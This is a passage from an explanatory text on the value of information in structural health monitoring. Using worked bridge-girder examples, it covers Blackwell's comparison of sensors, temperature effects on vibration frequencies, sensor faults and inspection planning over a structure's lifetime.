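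Blackwell connected this definition with a test that does not involve decisions. The test is whether someone who has the readings of the first source could imitate the second by adding random errors, which economists call garbling. The first supplier's alarm passes this test against the cheaper one. Suppose its owner randomly reports "alarm" 51.25% of the time when the alarm goes off and 38.75% of the time when it is silent. A damaged girder then produces a report of "alarm" with probability 0.9 × 0.5125 + 0.1 × 0.3875 = 0.5, and an undamaged one with probability 0.4, the same as with the cheaper system. An owner of the better alarm could therefore copy anything an owner of the cheaper one might do, so the better alarm can never be worth less.

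The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, then some garbling of the first reproduces the second. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible conditions. Sherman and Stein extended the proof to more conditions, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed their restriction to a finite number of outcomes.

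For two conditions and two readings, Blackwell's criterion requires each reading of the better sensor to move the probability of damage at least as far as the corresponding reading of the other. Many pairs of sensors fail this test. For example, a cautious alarm that detects damage with probability 0.6 and gives a false alarm with probability 0.02 is better than the original alarm at confirming damage but worse at ruling it out. When the cautious alarm sounds, the probability of damage rises from 0.10 to 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the original. When it is silent, the probability falls only to 0.043, compared with 0.012.

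Which alarm is worth more depends on the decision. For the repair costing 50, the original alarm is worth 27 and the cautious one 20.1. Now suppose the girder, the prior and both sensors stay the same, but repair is impossible and the owner would have to replace the girder for 250. The threshold probability for acting rises to 250/400 = 0.625. The original alarm cannot raise the probability that far, so it is worth nothing, while the cautious alarm is worth 4.5.

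Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, notes that Blackwell's condition is so strong that it generally leaves two signals unranked. The condition is even more demanding when there are more than two possible states. Blackwell's own example translates into a girder alarm that never goes off when there is no damage, goes off half the time for moderate damage and always goes off for severe damage. This alarm is more informative than one with probabilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. If the 0.50 were 0.51, the two alarms would be unranked, because any garbling of the first alarm goes off for moderate damage with a probability exactly halfway between the other two.

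*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes an ordering, due to the statistician Erich Lehmann, that ranks more pairs of information sources by considering only problems where higher actions suit higher states, as heavier repairs suit worse damage. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) show in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* that two sources that cannot be ranked on one reading each can sometimes be ranked when each supplies many independent readings. A bridge owner who has already specified the costs and the prior needs neither result and can calculate the value of each sensor directly.

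### Less uncertainty is not always worth more

An analyst who would rather not specify a decision could instead choose the sensor that reduces uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a girder that is either damaged or sound, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the owner is certain whether there is damage, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability of damage is 0.5. At the prior probability of 0.10, it is 0.47 bits. The original alarm reduces it to 0.26 bits on average, an information gain of 0.21 bits.

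That average combines two opposite changes in entropy. Silence removes most of the uncertainty, reducing the entropy to 0.10 bits, but saves no money. An alarm increases the entropy to 1 bit, because the owner was fairly confident that the girder was sound and now considers it equally likely to be damaged. All of the system's value nevertheless comes from the alarm.

Entropy reduction is also a poor guide to where to install the alarm. The alarm removes 0.53 bits on a bridge with a prior of 0.50 and is worth 5 there, but on a bridge with a prior of 0.125 it removes only 0.25 bits and is worth 35. Relying on entropy reduction can also lead to the wrong choice of sensor. The original alarm removes 0.21 bits and the cautious one 0.17, yet the original is useless for deciding whether to replace the girder.

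The two approaches agree when Blackwell's ordering applies. Entropy and the expected cost of the best action are both concave functions of the probability of damage, so a more informative sensor reduces both at least as much as a less informative one. For other pairs of sensors, the two approaches may disagree. Lindley, whose measure of information draws on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, applied it to experiments meant to yield knowledge rather than decisions. Knowledge may well be the right aim for a research bridge that engineers instrument to learn how concrete ages.

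### Improving the sensor or measuring something else

If a monitoring system recovers only part of the value of perfect information, its designer needs to know why. Sensors usually cannot measure damage directly. They measure what Straub and colleagues call an indicator, a quantity related to the structure's condition, loads or performance, such as the frequency at which a bridge vibrates. Errors can arise because the indicator does not reflect the structure's condition or because the system measures the indicator incorrectly.

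Their vibration example separates the two. The model has one period in which the system collects data and another that covers the rest of the structure's life, with a decision on retrofitting in between. The structure yields a benefit of 1 in each period if it performs normally. Straub and colleagues recalculated the value of the system with each source of error removed in turn:

| System | Value of information | Share of the maximum |
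|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.023 | 13% |
| Perfect measurement of the existing indicator | 0.062 | 35% |
| Perfect indicator, measured as well as now | 0.079 | 45% |
| Both perfect, so that the owner knows the condition exactly | 0.175 | 100% |

A perfect indicator alone would add 0.056 and perfect measurement alone 0.039, so in this example what the system measures matters somewhat more than how well it measures it. Removing both errors would add 0.152, much more than 0.095, the sum of the separate gains. Each improvement is worth more once the other is in place, because a precise reading is more useful when the quantity it measures is a reliable sign of damage. A designer who tests upgrades one at a time could therefore reject two that would be worth their cost together.

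### A parameter study of a truss bridge

Long, Döhler and Thöns (2020), in *Determination of structural and damage detection system influencing parameters*, made a more detailed study of a model steel truss girder with 29 members and a planned life of 50 years. The girder has no spare members, so it fails if any member fails. The monitoring system compares the girder's vibrations with a record from when the girder was undamaged and reports whether they have changed. The owner uses the system once, in a year before the first scheduled repair, and repairs the girder whenever its probability of failure reaches 1 in 10,000. Building the girder costs 100 units, failure costs 1,000 and each sensor costs 0.1.

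Long and colleagues' reference system has three accelerometers near the most heavily loaded members. They changed one feature at a time and calculated what they call the relative value of information, which is the value net of the sensors' price, as a fraction of the expected lifetime cost without monitoring.

| Feature | Settings tried | Effect on relative value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sensors | 1, 3, 5, 8 | Highest with 3 |
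| Position of three sensors | Five layouts | Highest near the most heavily loaded members |
| Measurement noise, relative to the signal | 1%, 5%, 50%, 100% | Falls as noise increases, but matters less in later years |
| False-alarm probability | 0.1%, 1%, 5% | Highest at 0.1%, and matters more in later years |
| Deterioration | Low, medium, high | Largest effect of all; highest at medium |

The result for deterioration resembles the peak at the repair threshold. Long and colleagues explain that monitoring at the medium rate avoids both needless repairs to slight damage and the high failure risk of severe damage. Deterioration began in year 15 at the low rate, year 10 at the medium rate and year 5 at the high rate. The best years to monitor were 19, 14 and 8, three or four years after deterioration started in each case. Because the faster rates also started earlier, the study cannot show how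 much of the effect is due to the rate alone.

Five or eight sensors were more likely to detect damage than three, but the extra readings improved the repair decisions too little to cover the cost of the extra sensors. The fall in value beyond three sensors is therefore consistent with the theorem that data cannot have negative value.

Long and colleagues also recommend making the false-alarm probability as small as possible, but their three settings can't support a recommendation that broad. Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more damage, and an alarm that never sounds has no value. The best false-alarm probability could be below 0.1%, or between 0.1% and 1%.

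### Which uncertainty is worth reducing

The same reasoning can show which unknown quantity to study. Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, recommend ranking a model's uncertain inputs by information value, the expected gain from learning one input exactly before making the decision. This gain, also called the value of partial perfect information, is the most that any measurement of that input could be worth.

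In their working example, an owner chooses between three systems that protect against an extreme load, such as a flood.

| Protection system | Price (million euros) | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 13 | 5.31 | 18.31 |
| Middle | 15 | 0.84 | 15.84 |
| Strongest | 17 | 0.12 | 17.12 |

The middle system is the best choice on present knowledge, but learning the strength of the weakest system is worth the most, at €459,000. If the weakest system proved stronger than expected, the owner could buy it instead and save up to €2.84 million. Learning the strength of the middle system is worth only €81,000. Learning the strength of the strongest system is worth nothing, because even if it prevented every loss, its price of €17 million would exceed the middle system's total cost of €15.84 million.

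The load is partly a matter of chance, so no study can reveal the largest load that will occur. But the owner can collect measurements of past loads to estimate the typical level, and knowing that level exactly would be worth €336,000. Straub, Betz and colleagues calculated that the value of the measurements rises with the number collected and levels off towards €336,000. It cannot exceed this amount because load measurements give no information about strength or failure costs.

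In the bridge example, suppose the owner could install several copies of the alarm whose errors were independent of each other. One is worth 27, two are worth 27.9, three 32.8, four 33.0 and five 34.3, and the value approaches a limit of 35 as more are added. The second alarm adds little because it rarely changes the decision. If the two disagree, they cancel out and the probability returns to 0.10, where the owner leaves the girder alone. A third alarm breaks the tie and adds 4.9. Liang gives an example in which a second independent reading adds nothing. An owner who stops buying readings as soon as one adds little may therefore stop too early. Extra copies of real alarms that share an indicator would add less value, because a change in temperature could cause errors in all of them at once.

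Straub, Betz and colleagues compare information value with the Sobol' index, a common measure of how much of the variation in a model's output is due to one input. They apply both to a proposed flood basin on the Danube in Bavaria, which has an expected net benefit of €6.8 million at a discount rate of 2% a year. At that rate, learning the ratio of indirect to direct flood damage would be worth up to €215,000, and learning the error in the assumed dike heights would be worth about €200. At 1%, the expected net benefit rises to €27.7 million and the information values of all 14 uncertain inputs drop to practically zero, because nothing the analysts could learn would be likely to stop the project. The information values are highest at about 2.5%, where the basin would only just break even, but the Sobol' indices are the same at every discount rate.

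The same paper describes a case in which further study had no value. Swiss geologists compared three possible regions for a nuclear waste repository by the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. The rate at which the rock is rising strongly affected this probability in all three regions, so the rate had large Sobol' indices. But Nördlich Lägern was the safest region at every plausible rate. Every uncertain input had zero information value for this comparison, which considered only erosion, one of the 13 criteria in the actual selection.

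## Modelling the damage and the data the sensors would produce

Every value calculated so far for the girder's alarm depends on a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1. A supplier can measure the false-alarm rate on undamaged bridges. Detection is harder to measure, because few owners will let anyone damage a girder to test the alarm. Analysts can simulate it instead. They generate a random history of damage, calculate its effect on the structure and then on something a sensor can measure, add measurement errors, and process the result as the real system would.

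According to Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub (2021), in *Value of information from vibration-based structural health monitoring*, earlier studies mostly skipped these steps and used hypothetical likelihoods, so their results are hard to transfer to real structures. The three researchers simulated the whole process for a two-span bridge. Their 2022 framework, which is the main example here, uses a similar bridge.

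### A random history of damage

Corrosion and fatigue damage a structure gradually, whereas a flood or an earthquake can damage it within hours. Kamariotis and colleagues put both kinds into one formula for the damage X after t years:

X(t) = A · t^B · exp(ω(t)) + D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N(t)

The product at the start is the gradual damage, and the sum is the damage from shocks.

- A sets the rate of gradual damage.
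- B sets its shape. If B is 1, damage grows by the same amount every year, and if B is 2, it quadruples when the time doubles.
- exp(ω(t)) is a random fluctuation around this curve.
- N(t) is the number of shocks so far. Shocks arrive at random, on average once every 25 years.
- D₁, D₂ and so on are the amounts of damage that the individual shocks add, 3.75 on average.

The damage in this example is scour, in which flowing water washes away the riverbed around the middle pier. The pier then supports the deck less stiffly:

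K(t) = K₀ / (1 + X(t))

K₀ is the stiffness of the undamaged support. With A and B at their average values, gradual damage reaches 0.485 after 50 years and leaves the support with 67% of its original stiffness. A single average shock to an undamaged pier leaves the support with 21%. About one in seven simulated bridges goes 50 years without a shock.

Gradual damage depends strongly on the exponent B, which has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. After 50 years, the damage is 0.10 if B is two standard deviations below its mean and 2.3 if B is two above. An analyst who fixed B at 2 would miss most of this spread and much of what monitoring could reveal.

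Kamariotis and colleagues acknowledge that a softer support is an indirect way to represent scour. They chose it so that the bridge's vibrations would change by about as much as published studies of scour report. They also assume that the damage from a shock does not depend on the condition of the pier, so on average a flood adds as much damage to a badly scoured pier as to a sound one.

### From damage to a processed reading

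A softer support increases the stresses in the deck, which reduces the load the bridge can carry. For each amount of damage, Kamariotis and colleagues calculate the remaining capacity. The probability of failure in a given year is the probability that the largest load that year, which is random, exceeds this capacity. They set the loads so that this probability is one in a million for the undamaged bridge.

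The softer support also lowers the bridge's natural frequencies, the rates at which it vibrates when something disturbs it. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the natural frequency is

f = (1/2π) · √(k/m)

Natural frequency is proportional to the square root of stiffness, so a 1% loss of stiffness lowers the frequency by only about 0.5%, and a 10% loss lowers it by about 5%. A bridge has many natural frequencies, each with its own pattern of movement, or mode. Local damage changes some frequencies more than others.

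Accelerometers record the shaking of the deck, and software has to work out the natural frequencies from those records. Kamariotis and colleagues therefore simulate the bridge under a random load and calculate the vertical acceleration at 12 points. They add noise equal to 5% of the signal and run the noisy records through an algorithm that engineers also use on real bridges. It extracts the three to five lowest natural frequencies without any measurement of the load.

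The researchers also model visual inspections, assuming that an inspector reports the amount of damage X with an error of about 15%. They describe this model as hypothetical because a real inspector reports what is visible, not a loss of stiffness.

### The likelihood of a frequency and of an alarm

To interpret a frequency, the owner needs its likelihood under each condition. Suppose the girder from the earlier sections vibrates at 4.00 hertz (cycles per second) when it is sound and at 3.80 when it is damaged. Measured frequencies scatter around the true one in a bell curve, the normal distribution, with a standard deviation σ of 0.078 hertz. The likelihood of a reading z is then

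p(z | x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(z − f(x))² / (2σ²))

where f(x) is the true frequency in condition x. This is a probability density, which measures how closely readings cluster around z, since a continuous reading has no chance of taking any one exact value. Bayes' rule needs only the ratio of the densities for the two conditions. A reading of 3.80 is 27 times as likely from a damaged girder as from a sound one, so it raises the probability of damage from 0.10 to 0.75. A reading of 3.90 is equally likely from both and leaves the probability at 0.10.

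A supplier can turn this reading into a yes/no alarm that sounds below a chosen level, such as 3.90 hertz. At that level, the probability of an alarm is 0.9 if the girder is damaged and 0.1 if it is undamaged, which are the supplier's figures for the original system.

Readings of 3.80 and 3.89 hertz both set off the alarm, so it doesn't tell the owner how low the reading is. For a single repair decision, that detail adds little value. An owner who saw the reading itself would repair if it was below 3.892 hertz, and the system would be worth 27.1 instead of 27. The detail matters more when the owner follows a slow trend over many years.

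The detection probability of 0.9 applies only to damage that lowers the frequency by 5%. With the same alarm level, the probability is 0.22 for a drop of 1%, 0.50 for 2.5% and 0.995 for 7.5%. Engineers plot these values as a probability-of-detection curve. A supplier who quotes a single detection probability should therefore state the size of damage it applies to.

Kamariotis and colleagues multiply several bell curves, one for each natural frequency. They set the standard deviation at 2% of the squared frequency, which is about 1% of the frequency itself. This number has to allow for errors in both the bridge model and the measurements, and in their 2021 paper they complain that most published studies do not properly justify the number they choose. For the girder, halving σ would raise the value of the system from 27 to almost 35, nearly the value of perfect information. Doubling it would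 reduce the value to about 14, even with the best alarm level.

### Telling damage from temperature

Weather can change a bridge's natural frequencies more than serious damage does. *Modelling variability in vibration-based PBSHM via a generalised population form* (Dardeno, Bull and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Alampalli made saw cuts across the bottom flanges of both main girders of a small bridge. The cuts lowered the bridge's natural frequencies by 2% to 11% above freezing, but ice in the supports raised them by 25% to 58% below freezing and hid the damage.

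The direction of the change also varies from bridge to bridge. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) compares two surveys of an overpass at temperatures more than 20°C apart. One sideways mode rose from 4 to about 5 hertz in summer, and a lengthwise mode disappeared, probably because the deck had expanded. Engineers therefore have to work out a separate temperature correction for each bridge.

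Suppose temperature makes the girder's frequency vary over the year with a standard deviation of 0.15 hertz, and nobody records the temperature. The total scatter rises from 0.078 to 0.169 hertz, and the value of the system falls from 27 to 13, even with the best alarm level. If the owner could correct the readings exactly for temperature, the value would return to 27.

Kamariotis and colleagues make the correction through Young's modulus, which measures the stiffness of a material. They multiply its value at 20°C by a factor θ that depends on the temperature T:

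θ(T) = Q + H · T + U · (1 − erf((T − Y)/τ))

Q + H · T is a straight line, along which the concrete loses about half a percent of its stiffness per degree. The remaining term represents freezing. The error function, erf, climbs smoothly from −1 to 1, so this term falls from 2U to zero as the temperature rises past Y, about −1°C. The width of the transition depends on τ. With average values for all five parameters, the concrete is about 47% stiffer at −10°C than at 20°C. (The paper's table of values swaps Q and H.)

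The five parameters differ from bridge to bridge, so the engineers estimate them for each new bridge, which they assume is undamaged at first. They record natural frequencies and temperatures for the first six months to a year of operation, long enough to include hot and cold extremes, and use Bayes' rule to narrow down the parameters. In the simulation, 50 sets of frequencies were enough to recover the true curve closely.

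From then on, the engineers use the curve to find the concrete's stiffness each day from the measured temperature. A computer model of the bridge predicts the frequencies for that stiffness and each possible amount of damage, and the engineers use Bayes' rule to compare these predictions with the measured frequencies. If the model predicts that an undamaged girder will vibrate at 3.85 hertz on a hot afternoon, a reading of 3.85 hertz no longer suggests a crack.

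Peeters and De Roeck (2001), in *One-year monitoring of the Z24-Bridge*, used almost a year of data from a Swiss bridge, collected before engineers deliberately damaged it. They fitted curves of vibration frequency against temperature to these data and drew a confidence interval around each curve. If a later frequency fell outside the interval, something other than temperature, such as damage, had probably caused the change. This method needs no mechanical model, but it does not show how much strength the bridge has lost. Chatzi and Spiridonakos, in *Use of a stochastically enhanced framework*, contrast such curves with methods that try to remove environmental effects from the vibration data.

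Both versions need a baseline recorded while the bridge is undamaged. If engineers install the sensors on a bridge that already has a crack, the crack becomes part of the baseline and the system can detect only further damage. This is a serious limitation, because owners most often consider monitoring for old bridges with known or suspected problems.

Kamariotis and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of successive readings as if their errors were unrelated, which they acknowledge is usually false. Suppose ten readings on one hot afternoon average 3.85 hertz, and the owner has no temperature correction. Multiplying the ten likelihoods makes damage practically certain, but if the owner accounts for the same heat affecting all ten readings, the probability of damage rises only from 0.10 to 0.15. A preposterior analysis that treats related readings as independent will therefore overstate how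 much the data can reveal.

Errors in different natural frequencies can also be correlated. *Confidence Intervals for Conditional Covariances of Natural Frequencies* (2025) examines 7.5 months of data from the KW51 railway bridge in Belgium, collected before its retrofit. The correlations between the bridge's natural frequencies depended strongly on the temperature of the steel and were highest below 0°C. *Higher-Order Multivariate Environmental Influences in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) found that these correlations also changed with combinations of temperature and humidity. Correcting for the average frequency at each temperature does not remove these patterns.

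Larger damage is easier to distinguish from the effects of temperature. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Real-Time Damage Assessment of Bridge Networks* (2025) simulated damage by rescaling the frequencies recorded on the Méndez-Núñez Bridge during a week in October 2023. The damage stood out clearly from the daily temperature changes, although one week is too short to include seasonal changes. Frequencies alone could not locate the damage, because damage in symmetric parts of the bridge affected them similarly. An owner who needs to know where to repair would also have to measure the mode shapes, which takes more sensors.

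### Few damage models and little damage data

The two-span bridge has a formula for its damage, but most structures do not. Kamariotis, Chatzi and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring-Supported Value Generation for Managing Structures and Infrastructure Systems*, warn that adequate quantitative models exist for only a small share of the processes that damage structures. Straub and colleagues note that in practice engineers mostly use abstract measures, such as a condition rating from an inspection. An analyst cannot work out from a rating of "poor" how much the frequencies would change.

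Straub and colleagues argue that a rough model is often enough. An engineer needs a detailed estimate of a bridge's reliability to decide whether it is safe, but only needs to understand how the data would affect that estimate to decide on sensors. They consider it more important to cover the whole process, even crudely, than to refine one part of it. For a quick analysis, they suggest dividing the structure's life into five-year steps. They concede that it takes considerable experience to find a simple model that still represents the effect of monitoring correctly.

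Once installed, a monitoring system can also improve a poor damage model. *Sequential Bayesian diagnosis and prognosis of structural deterioration from measured structural responses* (2026) uses 19 years of monitoring data to update the present and future failure probabilities of individual fatigue-prone details and of the whole structure. During the monitored years, the remaining risk was mainly that environmental loads would bring down an otherwise intact structure. A preposterior analysis can include this kind of learning. Kamariotis and colleagues update A and B along with the damage, so the simulated owner gets better at predicting future damage.

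Data from damaged structures are scarce because damaging a real one on purpose takes time and money. *Numerical benchmark for damage identification in Structural Health Monitoring* (Marafini, Zini and colleagues, 2026) provides three years of simulated hourly data from a steel beam fixed at both ends. Users can switch temperature, traffic load, sudden damage, slow damage and sensor faults on or off separately, so they can measure how often a detection method misses damage or raises a false alarm, and identify which disturbance is responsible. The simulated vibration comes from a single point and the beam responds linearly, so users cannot test whether a method would locate damage or work on cracks that open and close.

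Engineers can also share data between similar structures, an approach called population-based monitoring. If one bridge in a group has cracked, its record may show what to expect from the others. But structures that look identical can behave differently. Dardeno and colleagues measured four undamaged helicopter blades of the same design and found considerable variation in their vibrations. They also cite an experiment by Cawley on a beam fixed at one end, in which lengthening the beam by 2% changed its natural frequency 40 times as much as a cut through 2% of its depth. They model how the whole group normally vibrates, including the variation within it, so that engineers can compare new measurements with the model.

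Data borrowed from another structure can do harm if the two structures are too different. *Quantifying the value of information transfer in population-based SHM* (2023) warns that it can lead to unnecessary repairs or, worse, dangerous missed ones. The paper proposes choosing what to share by the value of information of the transfer, meaning its expected effect on maintenance decisions. Hughes, Delo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the value of positive transfer*, demonstrate the steps on laboratory-scale aircraft models, including how to assess similarity and predict whether a transfer will help.

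*Towards risk-informed PBSHM* (2023) suggests that, by the same reasoning, it may sometimes be optimal to let one structure fail, because the data from its failure could improve the management of all the others. This might make sense for a cheap component in a wind farm with hundreds of turbines, but it is hard to justify for a bridge in use.

### When one model both creates and interprets the data

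Kamariotis and colleagues use the same computer model to simulate the bridge's vibrations and to interpret them. Specialists call this an inverse crime because it leaves out a source of error present in every real system, the mismatch between the model and the actual structure.

The girder example shows how much this can overstate a system's value. Suppose the analyst's model assumes that damage lowers the frequency from 4.00 to 3.80 hertz, but real damage lowers it only to 3.92. In data simulated from the model, the alarm has a detection probability of 0.9 and a value of 27. On the real girder, the detection probability is only 0.40, and an owner who trusts the alarm gains 9.5. Running more simulations would not reveal the mistake, because they would all assume the same drop in frequency.

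Kamariotis and colleagues call the problem a built-in feature of preposterior analysis, and rightly say that any engineering analysis faces model error. One way to address the problem is to generate the data with a model that differs from the one used to interpret them, for example by having stiffer supports or a different pattern of cracking. The simulated owner then makes some of the mistakes a real owner would make. The analyst still has to guess how far the two models should differ.

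Measurements from a damaged structure remove the need to guess how damage would change the sensor data. In *Implementation of Decision Analysis on a Structural Health Monitoring System*, Del Pozo, Svendsen and Øiseth (2023) took a damage classifier's error rates from tests on a steel bridge, whose vibrations engineers had measured with and without damage. They used these rates to update the probabilities in a decision tree, and examined how the value of information changed with the costs. Because the rates come from measurements, they include effects that a computer model of the bridge would have got wrong, but they may not apply to a different bridge or a different kind of damage.

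### Unforeseen damage and unmonitored parts

Owners often install sensors partly to catch problems that nobody has thought of. A decision tree has no branch for such a problem, so the analysis leaves out the value of detecting it. Straub and colleagues suggest estimating how often similar structures have had unexpected problems of any kind.

Suppose records show that one in 100 comparable bridges has serious damage of some other kind, such as a seized bearing, with the same costs as a cracked girder. If the alarm detects half of these cases, its value rises from 27 to 28.8. The records give the rate of such damage, but the analyst has to guess the probability of detecting it, since it could take many forms. The approach doesn't work for a prototype, which has no comparable structures from which to estimate the rate.

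Another omission is what the sensor data imply about parts without sensors. Two girders from the same batch of steel, under the same traffic, are likely to crack at about the same age, so data about one are also evidence about the other. Straub and colleagues know of no simple general way to quantify this effect on a structure's reliability, but a small example shows that it can be large.

The example can be extended to a second girder that has no sensors but has the same costs and the same 0.10 probability of damage. This probability becomes 0.46 if the monitored girder is damaged and 0.06 if it is sound. An alarm on the monitored girder raises the probability of damage in the second to 0.26, which is above the repair threshold of 0.125, so the owner should repair both. The second repair adds 9.7 to the value of the alarm. If damage in the two girders were independent, the alarm would have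 no value for decisions about the second, so the analyst needs evidence of how closely damage in the two is related.

### When the sensors themselves fail

Sensors also deteriorate, often in the same salt air and damp that attack the structure. Giordano, Quqa and Limongelli (2023), in *The value of monitoring a structural health monitoring system*, distinguish faults that still leave usable information, such as a drifting or noisy signal, from faults that leave none. They make the likelihood depend on the state of the monitoring system as well as on the structure:

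P(reading | condition) = sum over system states of P(reading | condition, system state) × P(system state)

They assume that sensor faults are unrelated to structural damage, reasoning that a structure can be damaged without collapsing while its sensors keep working. But a flood or fire could well damage both.

Giordano and colleagues examine the value of checking the monitoring system with software that looks for faulty data. In their simulated example, the owner can keep a structure open, which costs 1 if it is damaged, or close it, which costs 0.5. The system's reading averages 1.0 for a healthy structure and 0.7 for a damaged one, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the system has a 50% chance of being faulty. They test drifts of different sizes and a check that is right either 80% or 100% of the time.

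Drift did the most harm at about 0.3, where a damaged structure with a drifting sensor gives the same readings as a healthy structure with a working one. Much larger drifts mattered less because they pushed the readings far enough outside the normal range to reveal the fault. A perfect check removed the effect of drift, since the owner can allow for a known shift, but it could only reduce the effect of noise.

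Giordano and colleagues then took fault rates from a cable-stayed bridge in China with a main span of 1,088 metres. Its 38 accelerometer channels produced 339,264 five-minute records in January 2012, and only 48% of them were free of faults. A machine-learning check trained on the good records passed 99% of the good data from February and caught 92% of the faulty data. The bridge was undamaged throughout, so the researchers had to assume how often the damage alarm would be right. They chose 90% of the time when the system worked and 50% when it did not.

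The owner must decide whether to close the bridge after an event such as a ship collision, with the same costs as before. If the prior probability of damage is 0.3, an alarm without a check raises it only to 0.49. Closing becomes worthwhile at 0.5, so the monitoring system alone is worth nothing. If the data have passed the check, an alarm raises the probability to 0.74 and the owner should close the bridge. The monitoring system and the check together are worth about 4% of the loss from keeping a damaged bridge open. At a prior probability of 0.5, the check adds no value because the owner should follow the alarm with or without it.

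Checking the sensors cannot restore the missing data. Suppose the girder's alarm has a 20% chance of being broken, in which case it sounds at random half the time. The alarm's value then falls from 27 to 20.6. A perfect check would raise it to 21.6, because the owner would know when to ignore the alarm, but only repairing the sensors could recover the other 5.4. The main practical benefit of a check may therefore be earlier repairs, which Giordano and colleagues do not model. Kamariotis and colleagues leave out both sensor failure and model error, so they describe their calculated benefits for the two-span bridge as upper limits.

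### Testing whether the decision survives other inputs

An owner does not need an exact value, only enough confidence that it exceeds the price. The analyst can therefore change each uncertain input until the decision to buy changes. For the original girder alarm at a price of 15, with the other inputs held constant, the limits are as follows:

| Input | Assumed | Worth buying if the input is |
|---|---|---|
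| Prior probability of damage | 0.10 | between 0.063 and 0.375 |
| Expected cost of leaving damage alone | 400 | between 267 and 2,600 |
| Detection probability | 0.90 | above 0.56 |
| False-alarm probability | 0.10 | below 0.37 |
| Drop in frequency due to damage | 5% | above 2.8% |
| Probability that the system is broken | 0 | below 0.375 |

A rough estimate of the prior is enough for the decision to buy. The decision is more sensitive to the assumed drop in frequency, which nobody can verify until a similar girder cracks. Buying would also no longer be justified at the Chinese bridge's fault rate of 52%, where the alarm would be worth only 10.4, or 13.0 with a perfect check. The owner may therefore do better to spend money on more durable sensors than on a more precise estimate of the prior.

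Changing one input at a time can make the decision look safer than it is. A prior of 0.07 and a detection probability of 0.7 are both within their limits, but together they reduce the value of the alarm to 12.5, less than its price. The analyst should therefore also test combinations, especially of inputs that are likely to be wrong together. For example, if damage changes the frequency less than expected, detection will be poorer and the healthy baseline will have to be more accurate.

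## Planning inspections and repairs over a structure's lifetime

In the calculations so far, the girder's owner gets one reading and makes one decision. A real monitoring system delivers readings for decades, and each year the owner has to choose between repairing and waiting. The alarm's lifetime value is not 27 times the number of years, because the 400 that an untreated crack costs already covers all the years in which the girder might fail. Over ten years, that multiplication would give 270, but an owner without the alarm expects to lose only 40.

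Earlier decisions also change what a reading means. Suppose that 2% of sound girders crack each year, that the alarm's errors are independent from year to year, and that an alarm has just raised the probability of damage from 0.10 to 0.5. If the owner repairs the girder and the alarm sounds again a year later, the probability of damage is only 0.16, because few girders crack so soon after a repair. If the owner leaves the girder alone, a second alarm raises the probability to 0.90. This year's action therefore affects the value of next year's reading, so the owner has to take future readings into account to choose the best action now.

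### Why nobody can solve the whole tree

With two possible readings and two possible actions a year, the tree splits four ways every year. After T years it has 4^T branches, even before the analyst adds the girder's true condition at the end of each one. Ten years give about a million branches, and 50 years give about 1.3 × 10^30, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years to evaluate at a billion branches a second.

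Listing every policy, as in the normal form, is worse. There are four policies for one year but 2^62, or about 4.6 × 10^18, for five years, because the owner could respond differently to every sequence of readings.

The number of possible plans also grows with the number of components in a structure. In *Optimal Adaptive Inspection and Maintenance Planning for Deteriorating Structural Systems*, Bismut and Straub (2021) allow three actions for each component: do nothing, inspect without repairing, or inspect and repair. A structure with 22 components then has 3^22, or about 31 billion, combinations of actions in a single year. They also cite a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that the general problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. No known method solves such problems in a time that stays manageable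 as they grow.

### Adding up costs over a lifetime

To compare policies, the analyst needs a single cost for a whole lifetime. In a slightly condensed form of Bismut and Straub's formulas, it is

Expected life-cycle cost = sum over t of γ^t × [S(t) × (inspection and repair costs in year t) + F(t) × c_F]

S(t) is the probability that the structure is still standing in year t, F(t) is the probability that it fails in that year, and c_F is the cost of failure. All the terms except c_F and γ depend on the data and the owner's response to them, so the analyst averages the total over the possible data. Bismut and Straub stop the calculation at the first failure and include the replacement structure and its upkeep in c_F.

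Kamariotis and colleagues leave out the costs of building and demolishing the structure. Unless the monitoring system is meant to postpone demolition, these costs are the same with and without it, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one life-cycle cost from the other.

The discount factor γ = 1/(1 + r), where r is the annual interest rate, converts a cost next year into its value today. Andriotis, Papakonstantinou and Chatzi (2019), in *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments*, give 0.95 to 0.98 as the typical range for infrastructure. The choice matters for monitoring because the owner buys the sensors now and saves money later. A system that saves 1 unit a year for 50 years is worth about 31 units today at a factor of 0.98, but only about 18 at 0.95.

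### Threshold rules

The simplest way to make the problem manageable is to consider only policies that can be described by a few numbers. Kamariotis and colleagues use three for their two-span bridge: an inspection interval, a limit on the failure probability for inspecting, and another for repairing.

Bismut and Straub plan inspections for a steel frame that represents the support of an offshore wind turbine and has 22 welds where fatigue cracks may grow. Four numbers define each plan: the interval between inspection campaigns, the annual failure probability that triggers an extra campaign, the number of welds to inspect each time, and an exponent used to rank the welds. A weld's rank depends on its own probability of failure and on how much its failure would weaken the frame. They rank the welds this way because it takes less computation than calculating the value of information of inspecting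 each one. Inspectors repair every crack they find.

The search for the best four numbers goes as follows:

1. The analyst draws many trial sets of the four numbers at random.
2. For each set, a computer simulates how cracks might grow over the frame's life and what inspectors following the rule would find.
3. After each simulated inspection, the computer updates the failure probabilities of all the welds, including those nobody inspected, and adds up the discounted costs.
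4. The analyst keeps the cheapest sets, draws new ones near them, and repeats the process.
5. Finally, the analyst fits a smooth surface to all the simulated costs, which evens out the luck of individual histories, and looks for its lowest point.

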